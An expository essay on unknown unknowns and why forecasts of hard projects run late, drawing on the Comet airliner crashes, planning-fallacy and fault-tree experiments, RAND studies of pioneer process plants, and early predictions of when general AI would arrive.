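# Unknown unknowns and the difficulty of predicting how hard general AI is to build

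## What is an unknown unknown?

An unknown unknown is a factor that a forecaster has not thought of and so cannot include in a forecast. Engineers and defence planners introduced the term for problems that emerge only after work has begun. Artificial intelligence researchers have been predicting since the 1950s when machines will match people at most intellectual work, and the earliest predictions failed. Anyone making such a prediction has to judge how hard the remaining work is, and that work may include problems that nobody has recognised yet.

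Planners use the term alongside two others. A known known is a fact that the forecaster has and can use. A known unknown is a question that the forecaster has listed but cannot yet answer. An unknown unknown is a question that is not on the list. The crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service, show how the three differ and how hard it can be to say afterwards which of them the engineers faced.

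### Metal fatigue in the Comet

Metal fatigue is the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads, each too small to break it on its own. The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as the airliners then in service, so its cabin had to hold air at a much higher pressure than the air outside. This stretched the metal skin, which then relaxed, once in every flight. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) gives the pressure difference as about 8¼ pounds per square inch, 50% more than usual.

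De Havilland's engineers knew that figure and the strength of their alloy, so both were known knowns. The endurance of the wings was a known unknown. Between 1949 and 1951, designers everywhere were learning that gusts could break a wing far earlier than they had expected, and de Havilland and the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government research centre at Farnborough, tested the Comet's wing under repeated loads. The company relied on a single large load to test the cabin. British rules called for a test at one and a third times the working pressure, and de Havilland tested at double. Both the company and the Air Registration Board, which set the technical requirements for civil aircraft, believed that a cabin undamaged by this test would not fail from fatigue in service.

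By late 1952 official committees had begun to draft rules for repeated loading of cabins too, so in 1953 de Havilland took the front section of cabin from its earlier tests and applied the working pressure over and over. The skin cracked at the corner of a window, but only after some 18,000 applications. The company wanted about 10,000 pressurised flights from each aircraft, and no Comet had yet made many more than 800, so the cabin seemed strong enough to last.

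On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. A committee of the airline, the manufacturer and the Board listed possible causes, including vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty flying controls, fatigue, a burst window and an engine fire. It thought fire was the most likely cause. Engineers modified the fleet, and the Board's chairman told the minister that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause". Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people.

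Engineers at Farnborough then put a complete Comet cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its pressure to simulate flights. The cabin failed after 3,060 flights, including those it had made in service, and the crack began at the corner of a window. Gauges near that corner indicated a stress of more than 40,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the skin. De Havilland had used a figure of 28,000, which was an average over two or three inches of metal and so didn't show the higher stress at the edge.

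The section used in the 1953 test had already been through the earlier test at double pressure, which permanently stretched the metal at the most heavily stressed points. Those points then carried less stress at ordinary pressure, so the section outlasted any new cabin. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the American aviation regulator's study of the crashes, calls the reuse of that section the "significant misstep". The British court was more cautious, saying that direct proof was impossible but that the stretching was at least a partial explanation for the good result.

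### Who knew about fatigue?

Engineers had known of metal fatigue for more than a century before the Comet inquiry. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, from the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, dates the first publication on it to 1837 and the first railway failures to the 1840s. It argues that engineers poorly understood how to analyse and test a design for fatigue. The Nevil Shute Norway Foundation's *Metal fatigue and the real Mr.Honey* recalls a 1949 meeting at which a Farnborough engineer warned that parts with an average life of 10,000 hours could miss that average by thousands of hours. Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway* had already described a scientist who predicts that fatigue will bring down an airliner. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, the Crown's counsel opened the Comet inquiry by citing the novel.

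The designers had also considered fatigue in the cabin. The FAA states that nobody considered it after the Elba crash, but the evidence in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report is less simple. The committee's chairman testified that wing fatigue had seemed much more likely than cabin fatigue, because the load on a cabin changes far less often. De Havilland's designers thought that 18,000 test cycles had removed any doubt. Their chief structural engineer told the court he had known that an overload might lengthen the life of the test section, but had judged the margin wide enough to allow for it. The company had not suspected how high the stress was at the edge of the window, so it did not realize how badly the overload could distort the result.

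The Comet is an awkward example of an unknown unknown, although John Newhouse used it as one in the *New Yorker* in 1982 and others have followed him. The engineers had considered metal fatigue and wrongly concluded that it wasn't a problem. Forecasters treat a mistaken conclusion like this as a known known, so they leave out the risk just as completely as they would a factor nobody had thought of.

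The case also shows two kinds of ignorance. De Havilland lacked some knowledge that nobody had yet. Walker, who ran the structures department at Farnborough, reported in *Pressure‐cabin Fatigue* (1956) that the tests had shown the fatigue life of cabins to be possibly "more critical than had generally been supposed". Other knowledge was already available. The court learned that methods existed for calculating the stress in a pressure cabin, and it urged manufacturers to use them more widely, along with strain gauges. It still cleared the company of blame because its designers had followed what was then good practice.

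The same ambiguity came up on the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In an exchange that included the message *unknown unknowns* (Lighter, 2011), Lighter defined the term as an unknown that nobody has even thought of yet, and David Barnhart replied that what one group does not know, another may. Barnhart's point is the useful one for forecasting, because it means that an unknown unknown is relative to a particular forecaster at a particular time. The forecaster can find the answer by asking around if somebody else has it, but otherwise only experiment or experience will reveal it, and the forecaster cannot tell in advance which situation applies.

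A list of possible causes has the same weakness when it is drawn up after an accident. Walter Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, was not fully satisfied that fatigue explained both crashes, because both aircraft had failed at a third, or slightly more, of the life of the aircraft tested in the tank. He could name no other cause, but he told the court that elimination makes fatigue the most probable cause only for someone completely confident of having eliminated every alternative. The committee that met after the Elba crash had also worked through a list, and had been wrong. Farnborough had better grounds for its conclusion because it also had evidence from the tank failure and the marks of fatigue on the wreckage.

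### Where the term comes from

American defence contractors and officers were using the phrase by the late 1960s. In 1968 Lieutenant General William Bunker divided the technical problems of complex weapons into "the known unknowns, and the unknown unknowns". The same year Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell wrote of "unanticipated unknowns" in a study for the aerospace industry's trade association. The interest was partly financial. Lighter quotes a statement from a 1969 Senate hearing on contracts that fixed the price of production before engineering development. It warned that development, with its unknowns and unknown unknowns, could strongly affect the cost. By then the industry had shortened the phrase to "unk-unk", and *Fortune* had used it in a headline about Lockheed.

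Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous in February 2002, when a journalist asked him about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld says he heard a version of it in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA who served with him on a commission on missile threats. Some members of that commission worried that intelligence briefers were treating a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it was not happening. A forecaster makes the same mistake by concluding that there are no obstacles because a search found none.

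### Risk and uncertainty

Knight (1921) drew an older distinction, between risk and uncertainty, in the economics book *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not know the distribution, usually because the situation is so unusual that there are too few similar instances to form a group.

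A known unknown is a risk if somebody has the statistics for it, and an uncertainty if nobody has. How long a Comet cabin would last was an uncertainty. The court noted that cabins built from the same drawings can differ by a factor of nine or more in the number of heavy loads they survive. One test therefore cannot show whether the cabin tested was weak, strong or ordinary. Hundreds of tests would have supplied the statistics to make the cabin's life a risk, but no manufacturer could afford to destroy hundreds of cabins.

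Unknown unknowns are harder still to foresee. Knight added, almost as an afterthought, events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. He observed that people facing uncertainty still express their opinions as odds and act on them much as they would on the odds of a game, and he did not conclude that they should stop. He also thought that even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular when grouped by almost any feature they share, an idea that much of modern forecasting relies on.

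### Forecasting general AI

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters' definitions differ on whether the system must do all such work or only most of it, whether it is compared with an average person or an expert, and whether physical tasks count. A stricter definition can only make the predicted date later, so two people who predict different years may still agree about the technology.

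The event being predicted is the first time such a system exists and can do the work. Its spread through the economy comes later and depends on cost, law, trust and habit. The Comet airliner first flew in July 1949 but did not carry fare-paying passengers until May 1952, so a correct prediction of one date would have been nearly three years off for the other.

The difficulty of building general AI depends on both the problems researchers can already name and those they can't. For the second group, both the number of problems and their size matter. De Havilland's engineers knew about fatigue but misjudged the size of the problem. Unknown unknowns can also speed work up. As a small example, engineers elsewhere had deliberately used the kind of stretching that spoiled the 1953 test to make parts last longer. Someone who had never heard of it would have predicted too short a life for those parts.

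Suppose a bookkeeper has to move a small firm's accounts to new software. She allows three days to export the records, five to correct them and two to train her colleagues, for a total of two working weeks. Forecasters call this an inside view, which is an estimate built from the details and steps of the particular project.

Then she telephones nine similar firms that have made the same change. The quickest took three weeks, the slowest eleven, and the middle one five. An estimate based on how similar projects turned out is called an outside view, and the past cases it uses, here the nine firms, are its reference class. Unlike her list of steps, which allows time only for what she has thought of, the nine results include delays that surprised those firms. But the estimate depends on which firms she chooses, and for a project as new as the Comet, whose designers were by the court's account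 going beyond previous experience, it is hard to tell which past cases are similar enough to count.

If she thinks she is as likely as not to finish within five weeks, then five weeks is her median forecast. It is not a deadline, since she gives herself an even chance of running over. We also can't tell from it how likely she thinks she is to need eleven weeks.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the bookkeeper gives forty jobs dates that she thinks she has an even chance of meeting, she should finish about twenty of them on time. Finishing only eight on time would suggest that she sets her dates too early. She could learn almost nothing about her calibration from one job, whether it was early or late.

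## Why do people underestimate how hard a new project will be?

Psychologists can learn little from a single job, so they collect many predictions and compare them with the outcomes. In most of their experiments, people finish later than they predicted. Engineers have done the same with cost estimates, which fell further short of final costs when the technology was new. Things missing from the plan explain part of this. But some estimators understate costs on purpose, and projects whose estimates are too low by accident are more likely to go ahead, so an overrun does not prove that anyone forgot anything.

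### The planning fallacy

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli schools. He recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that he asked everyone to write down how long the team would need to finish a draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox thought about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, yet his own estimate had been in the same range as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

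Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy in 1979. People expect a task to take less time than similar tasks have taken, even when they know how long those tasks took. Fox knew how similar projects had gone, but he did not use this outside view until somebody asked him about them.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses to predict as accurately as they could when they would submit. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and fewer than a third submitted by the date they had given. These averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the true average error was larger.

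The interviewer had also asked the students when they would finish "if everything went as poorly as it possibly could". Only about half had submitted by that date, although a worst-case estimate should cover nearly every outcome, so many of them underestimated the possible delays even when asked to imagine the worst. The average worst-case estimate was 48.6 days, a week less than the average actual time, but a gap of that size could be chance in so small a group.

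Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times (the maximum is 1). Their predictions were therefore a good guide to which theses would take longest, even though they were inaccurate about how long each would take.

In another experiment, 104 students each named one academic task and one other task, such as mending a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. On average, they expected the academic tasks to take 5.8 days and the others 5.0, but they took 10.7 and 9.2. The students were on average 74% sure of finishing the academic task by the date they gave, but only 37% did, half as many as if they had been well calibrated.

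Many of the academic tasks had deadlines set by someone else, and the students mostly met them. But they finished close to the deadline, when they had predicted they would finish about a week early. They knew the deadline, and it strongly influenced when they finished, but they gave it hardly any weight in their predictions.

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 more students to think aloud into a tape recorder while making a prediction. In the 67 usable recordings, 71% of the thoughts were about how the student would do the work. Only 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about past experience. When the researchers asked about an earlier task that had run late, the students tended to blame outside circumstances that were temporary and specific to that task. The paper gives the example of an academic who gets no work done at the weekend because the in-laws are visiting. The in-laws will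 be away next weekend, so the academic expects to finish everything then.

That reasoning is right about the in-laws but wrong about the weekend, because each delay has its own cause, and although most of those causes won't recur, another usually takes their place. A planner who explains each past delay separately never learns to expect delay in general. This is the mechanism most relevant to unknown unknowns, because the next delay may have a cause the planner has never encountered.

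The thesis writers took 64% longer than they predicted, while the students who thought aloud took 18% longer. The researchers had asked the second group to state their deadline before predicting, which may have helped. The students who mentioned past experience were not clearly more accurate than the others. But when the researchers told some students in a further experiment to connect their past experience with the prediction, the optimism disappeared. Other psychologists have since found that people underestimate completion times in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a later paper on ways to correct the bias.

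None of this shows how much of the error comes from factors people didn't think of. A student's essay may be late because she forgot a step, misjudged a step she had listed, or went to a party instead of working.

### What people leave out of a list

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) separated omission from these other errors. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches, much like the committee's list after the Comet crash near Elba. Engineers assign a probability to each branch to work out how likely the system is to fail. The psychologists drew a fault tree for a car that won't start. Six main branches covered the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh was labelled "all other problems".

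Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that failed to start and to divide the 100 among the branches of the tree. A group of 93 students saw the full tree. Two smaller groups each saw a tree with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers told every group that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

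Cars can still fail in ways that a diagram leaves out. Students who saw the shortened tree should therefore have given "all other problems" as much as the first group, who saw the full tree, gave to "all other problems" and the three missing branches combined. The psychologists later ran the test on professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

| Who judged | Branches removed | "All other problems" on the full tree | On the shortened tree | What it should have been |
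|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the top row, the missing branches were worth 39 percentage points, but the students moved only 6 of those points to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they could still see. With no branch for the starting system or the ignition system, they attributed 43% of failures to the battery instead of 26%.

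Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, but their data show a larger difference than this suggests. The mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing share, while the students who saw the same shortened tree moved about a sixth. The comparison is rough because there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, but a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error and still did not correct for it fully.

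The psychologists also asked how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason, and people who had seen a shortened tree gave lower estimates. Similarly, a short list of obstacles seems to make a whole project look easier. In another test in *Fault Trees*, people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. A forecaster who divides the familiar obstacles finely may therefore give even less weight to the unfamiliar ones.

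This is the most direct evidence on unlisted factors, because the experimenters knew exactly what was missing and could measure how much people allowed for it. In a real project, nobody knows what is missing until it turns up, and by then its effects are mixed with those of other errors.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The instructions described the branches on the page as "major deficiencies", so a student could reasonably have assumed that any missing causes were minor. The missing causes were also familiar ones, such as flat batteries, which everyone had presumably heard of and could have remembered. People who allow too little for causes they know about will probably also allow too little for causes they have never heard of, but the experiment did not test that.

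A complete list of a system's parts can also mislead. Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which experts knew about every part of a system but overlooked a connection between them. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the builders had not kept the systems' electrical cables apart. An engineer who checked each cooling system separately could have missed the risk that one fire would damage them all.

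### Pioneer process plants

A pioneer plant is the first of its kind, such as a refinery built around a chemical process that no company has used commercially. In the 1970s the estimated cost of making synthetic fuel from coal and shale kept rising, even after adjusting for inflation, and the US Department of Energy asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to find out why. For *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) collected confidential records on 44 plants from 34 companies. The plants had cost $7.5 billion in 1980 dollars. Most were chemical plants, because companies had built too few synthetic fuel plants to study. The sample also included some standard designs for comparison.

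For the 40 plants with good enough cost records, the researchers divided each estimate by the plant's final cost. An estimate of $80 million for a plant that cost $100 million scores 0.8, and a perfect estimate scores 1. They first adjusted the figures for inflation and for changes in the plant's planned size. They also removed the effects of strikes, bad weather and new regulations, so that the remaining error was about the plant itself.

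Companies' early cost estimates were much too low on average. The companies had generally assumed that an early estimate would be within about 40% of the final cost, that the last estimate would be within 5%, and that overestimates and underestimates would balance out. The estimates improved as the engineering advanced, but by then the companies had often committed much of the money.

Most of the variation in cost-estimate error was associated with three features of the project: how far the technology departed from earlier plants, how thoroughly the company had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. Many people in the industry instead blamed inflation, regulation and bad luck. The researchers had also expected regulation to be a major cause, and report that they were "almost completely wrong". New rules did make plants more expensive, but estimators had mostly anticipated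 them.

Merrow and colleagues measured how unproven each plant's technology was by counting the process steps that were new at commercial scale and recording their share of the estimated capital cost. They also recorded how much larger the equipment was than any used before, and whether engineers knew the flows of heat and material from earlier plants or only from theory. The more unproven technology a plant contained, the further its cost estimates fell short. Plants with more unproven technology also tended to perform worse after opening. More than half of all plants missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up.

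The researchers' explanation is close to the fault-tree result. Engineers working on a new process identify some uncertainties early, do extra design work on them and add money to the estimate to cover them. They miss other problems however thorough their analysis, so the estimate includes nothing for those. Fixing such a problem once it appears nearly always raises the cost, because the plant then needs another unit to remove impurities, a metal that resists corrosion, or extra storage to cover breakdowns. A design includes only the equipment its designers think it needs, so most discoveries add to it.

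The problems tend to look obvious afterwards. Merrow and colleagues give examples of what engineers say then, such as that everybody knows a certain material sets like concrete, or that a colleague found the impurity in 1963. As with metal fatigue in the Comet, often someone already knew about the problem, but the knowledge had not reached the people making the estimate.

Defining a project poorly has a similar effect. Without a detailed design, estimators leave out items that the plant will need. They also imagine a convenient site if they don't have a real one, which the researchers call the "Anytown, U.S.A. syndrome". Several companies building next to their own existing plants told the researchers that they had overestimated how well they knew the site, and so had badly underestimated the cost.

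An earlier review by the same research project, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), also linked errors to the level of innovation and to how well planners had defined the system. It covered several kinds of large project, including weapons and public works, so the pattern is not limited to chemistry.

The most useful finding for a forecaster is that these features are visible early. Nobody could have predicted which problem would delay a given plant, but the amount of new technology gave a fair indication of how much trouble to expect. But this is much harder to apply to general AI. A plant's engineers could work out the percentage of capital going to new steps because they had a list of all the steps. There is no such list for general AI, so nobody can say what share of the steps is new.

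### Fat-tailed overruns

Companies usually allowed one to six months to start up a finished plant. The great majority of plants in the RAND sample took four months or less, but the average was seven because a few took much longer, including one that took 34. Costs followed the same pattern. When Merrow and colleagues divided the actual cost by the estimate, a few terrible estimates dominated the statistics, which is partly why they divided the estimate by the actual cost instead.

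Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme results are much more common than they would be under the normal, bell-shaped curve. Suppose a government runs 10,000 projects and about 1,600 go more than 50% over budget. If the overruns follow a normal curve centred on zero, about 230 projects will go more than 100% over, and probably none will go more than 200% over. If instead each doubling of the overrun cuts the number of projects that exceed it to a third, about 530 will go more than 100% over, about 180 will go more than 200% over, and about 60 will go more than 400% over. In this second case, the government needs to plan for projects that cost more than five times their budget, even though the number that go more than 50% over is the same.

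Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and Alexander Budzier found this kind of pattern in information technology. The 1,471 IT projects in their *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011) went over budget by 27% on average, but one in six went over by an average of 200%. Those large overruns more than account for the overall average, so the other projects together must have come in slightly under budget. In 2022 Flyvbjerg, Budzier and other colleagues studied more than 5,000 IT projects and concluded that the overruns follow a power law, meaning that each time the size of an overrun doubles, the share of projects with overruns at least that large falls by a constant factor.

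Managers can easily fail to learn from experience how often projects go wildly wrong. If one project in six does, independently of the others, then about 16% of managers will run ten projects in a row without such a failure, and their records will make them look like good estimators. A median forecast can also miss these failures, because the median doesn't depend on how badly the worst projects go.

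Overrun statistics also depend heavily on which projects they include. The Standish Group, a consultancy, reported in 1994 that software projects cost 189% more than planned on average, and researchers and government advisers repeated the figure for years. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (2006), Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold noted that comparable surveys had found average overruns of roughly a third, and concluded that the consultancy's way of choosing projects may have strongly favoured failures. Someone using these averages to correct a $1 million budget would raise it to $2.9 million with the first figure and about $1.3 million with the second.

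### Deliberate understatement

An estimate can be too low because the person who made it wanted the project approved. Buehler and colleagues accept that advocates of large government projects may deliberately underestimate them. Planners originally estimated that the Sydney Opera House would cost $7 million and be finished in 1963. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Those figures alone don't show whether the planners were mistaken or dishonest. Plant owners told the RAND researchers that they distrusted estimates from a process's developers, partly because the developers were trying to sell it and partly because they had little experience of building plants.

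People underestimate projects even when they gain nothing from a low estimate, so dishonesty can't be the whole explanation. Buehler and colleagues told some of their students in advance that the study would check the accuracy of their predictions, and those students were just as optimistic as the others. Slovic and colleagues describe a stricter test, with money at stake. In experiments on general knowledge and causes of death, people had given odds on whether their own answers were right. In one experiment on causes of death, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time. The researchers then offered a bet that would pay off for anyone whose high odds were accurate. Most people were eager to take the bet, which they would have refused if they had known they were exaggerating. They lost substantial sums, which the researchers gave back.

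Experts make sincere errors of this kind too. Seven internationally known engineers, with no contract to win by being wrong, predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges did.

These results show that people underestimate even when they are honest, but they do not rule out that planners of large projects understate costs deliberately. The best evidence would be private estimates that the same planners wrote before their public ones. Comparing companies would also help. Merrow and colleagues expected less cost growth in companies that had estimates checked by staff who were not promoting the project. They also expected private companies to leave less room for deliberate understatement than government weapons programmes do. The link between new technology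 and overruns cannot show whether planners are honest, because an estimator who wants a low number has the most freedom when details are vague, as they usually are for a new process.

Bad management is another possible cause. GAO's *Department of Energy*, a review by the US Congress's audit office, examined 12 major Energy Department projects with total costs of about $27 billion. Nine had exceeded their original cost or schedule estimates, one of them by $7.9 billion, and the auditors mainly blamed weak oversight and poor management of contractors. The RAND researchers could not quantify bad management, so they could not remove its effect from their figures. Bad management and unforeseen problems are also hard to separate in practice. For example, the auditors complained that officials had approved construction before the designs were complete enough, which also makes a project more likely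 to run into problems that nobody has identified.

### Selection

Overruns can appear even if every estimator is honest and their errors average out to zero. Suppose a company is considering 90 plants that would each cost $100 million. Its estimators put 30 of them at $80 million, 30 at $100 million and 30 at $120 million, so they are right on average. The board builds only the plants estimated at less than $90 million. Every plant it builds costs 25% more than its estimate, and the plants estimated at $120 million never get built, so nobody finds out that those estimates were too high.

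New technology makes this worse because the errors in the estimates are larger. If the estimates had been $60 million, $100 million and $140 million, the same board would have seen overruns of 67%. Selection can therefore produce the pattern that the RAND researchers found, with larger overruns for newer technology, even if estimators forget nothing. Their account of how companies work suggests that this selection does happen, since a project with a high early estimate may stay in research while designers look for something cheaper.

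To tell selection from a real bias, we need estimates for projects that did not go ahead. Merrow and colleagues provide a little of this evidence. They first looked at ten energy plants, only four of which had been built, and the estimates for all ten had risen sharply, even after adjusting for inflation. Choosing to build the plants that looked cheap cannot explain why estimates also rose for the six unbuilt plants. Earlier selection might explain it, because a project only gets a second estimate if its first was acceptable.

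Selection cannot explain two of the results from the psychological experiments. The students with theses to finish had not chosen them over other proposals because they looked quick, and the fault-tree experiment involved no project. Selection could have played some part when students picked tasks that they meant to finish within a week, because they would have picked tasks that looked short. In industry, it probably adds to the bias that the experiments measured. The economist Albert Hirschman thought that ignorance of difficulty could even be useful, because it leads people to take on worthwhile projects that they would otherwise have refused.

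Selection can also affect who makes the forecasts. People who think a problem will be solved in ten years are more likely to devote a career to it than people who think it will take a hundred. Anyone who asks specialists for a date will therefore hear mostly from optimists, even if opinion was evenly balanced among everyone who considered the problem.

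## Were the first predictions of general AI too optimistic?

The best-known early predictions of general AI were far too optimistic. A handful of researchers made them between the late 1950s and 1970, and the dates they gave passed long ago. Most of their colleagues published no date. In a 1972 survey of computer scientists close to the field, most expected a much longer wait, though a majority were also too early.

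### The dated predictions

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), written for the conference that launched the field, gives no date for general AI. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, working from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of a few problems, such as using language, forming concepts and getting machines to improve themselves. That was a lot to hope for from one summer, but a much smaller claim than a prediction of general AI.

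Predictions with dates soon followed. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, traced many early predictions to their original sources so that he could read them in context. Most of the predictions in the table come from his review. The table also includes one by the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good, from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965, and one that Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT. Herbert Simon was one of the founders of AI research.

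| Year | Who | Prediction | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines able to do any work a man can do | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" |
| 1962 | Good | A machine that sets off explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 |
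| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (range 1984 to 2004) |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to Darrach | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 |

No such machine existed by any of these dates, including 2016, when Minsky died. But the predictions differ in how ambitious and how firm they were.

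Writers often date Simon's prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to a 1960 essay. He doubts that Simon meant general AI, because Simon says in the same passage that people will keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This is a weak reason for doubt, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or make four house calls in a day, and a person can process ten invoices or make two house calls. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up 25 invoices for each house call, while a person gives up only five. A firm that is short of machines will therefore send people on the house calls.

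Simon also separated his technical prediction from his economic one. He wrote that machines would "technologically" be capable of any work, and then described what people would "economically" still do. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks Simon's predictions about the division of work have held up remarkably well. The technical prediction, which reads most naturally as a prediction of general AI by 1980, has not held up.

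In 1962 Good guessed 1978, which was 16 years away. By 1970 he had changed his guess to 1994, which was 24 years away. He was also more careful than Simon to state his uncertainty. His 1959 estimate applied only if somebody built the machine within a century, which he thought likely but not certain. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000, so this one miss is little evidence that he was badly calibrated. His standard was also higher than general AI, since his machine had to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

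Alan Turing allowed more than twice as long as Simon. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls that Turing, writing in 1950, thought sixty programmers working for fifty years could produce a machine that thinks as well as a person. Turing's date of 2000 was also too early.

### Did Minsky promise a machine in three to eight years?

Minsky may never have made the most extreme prediction in the table. It comes from an article in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach, the journalist who wrote it, reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this was somewhat wishful, and that many of them said 15 years instead.

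Minsky denied saying the words quoted in the article. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI which report that Minsky protested when the article came out, and one adds that he wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

Other parts of the article are unreliable. Darrach describes watching Shakey roll down a corridor, look into several rooms and push a ramp against a platform to reach a block. Bert Raphael, a project leader, said his team was changing computer systems throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

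Minsky's later account of his own views is not fully reliable either. He recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, his co-author on the Dartmouth proposal, that an intelligent machine would take between four and 400 years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, or McCarthy giving anything like it before 1977. Minsky's published 1967 estimate of a generation is better evidence. He may have become much more optimistic by 1970, when he was quoted as predicting eight years at most, but the 1970 quotation is too doubtful to use as evidence of what he thought.

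### What other computer scientists expected

At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed computer of the day could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another signer of the Dartmouth proposal, wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all.

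Shannon also thought that forecasters of technology are usually too cautious. He wrote that they extend the past in a straight line when progress is often exponential, and that they cannot foresee "great and sudden mutations in scientific evolution". His example was someone who predicts faster trains and dismisses aeroplanes as fanciful. Such mutations are unknown unknowns that speed up progress, but his colleagues were soon surprised by obstacles that slowed their work.

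Muehlhauser concludes that some of the earliest researchers, but not all, thought general AI might take only a couple of decades. The vast majority of early AI publications contain no opinion on how fast the field would move, so he can't say what share of them held this view, and Simon and Minsky may have been unusual.

The one survey from the period, published in 1973 by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, suggests that they were. The 67 respondents, British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, said in 1972 when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). *Michie Survey*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, instead reports that almost all of them expected to wait more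 than 20 years. The two summaries probably differ in how they treat people who answered "20 years". By either count, the median respondent expected to wait more than 20 years, and probably closer to 50.

AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* observed that, in the mid-2010s, almost three quarters of these answers could still have turned out right. But the fifty years ran out in 2022 without a computer of adult human intelligence, so nearly 60% of the respondents were too early. The typical respondent made the same kind of error as Simon, but a much smaller one.

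The comparison isn't quite fair to Simon. By 1972 the respondents had watched the field for about fifteen years since Dartmouth, and Good, who had watched it just as long, had lengthened his own estimate. Some of the gap between the survey and the famous predictions may therefore come from what people learned during the 1960s. The respondents also weren't asked how sure they were.

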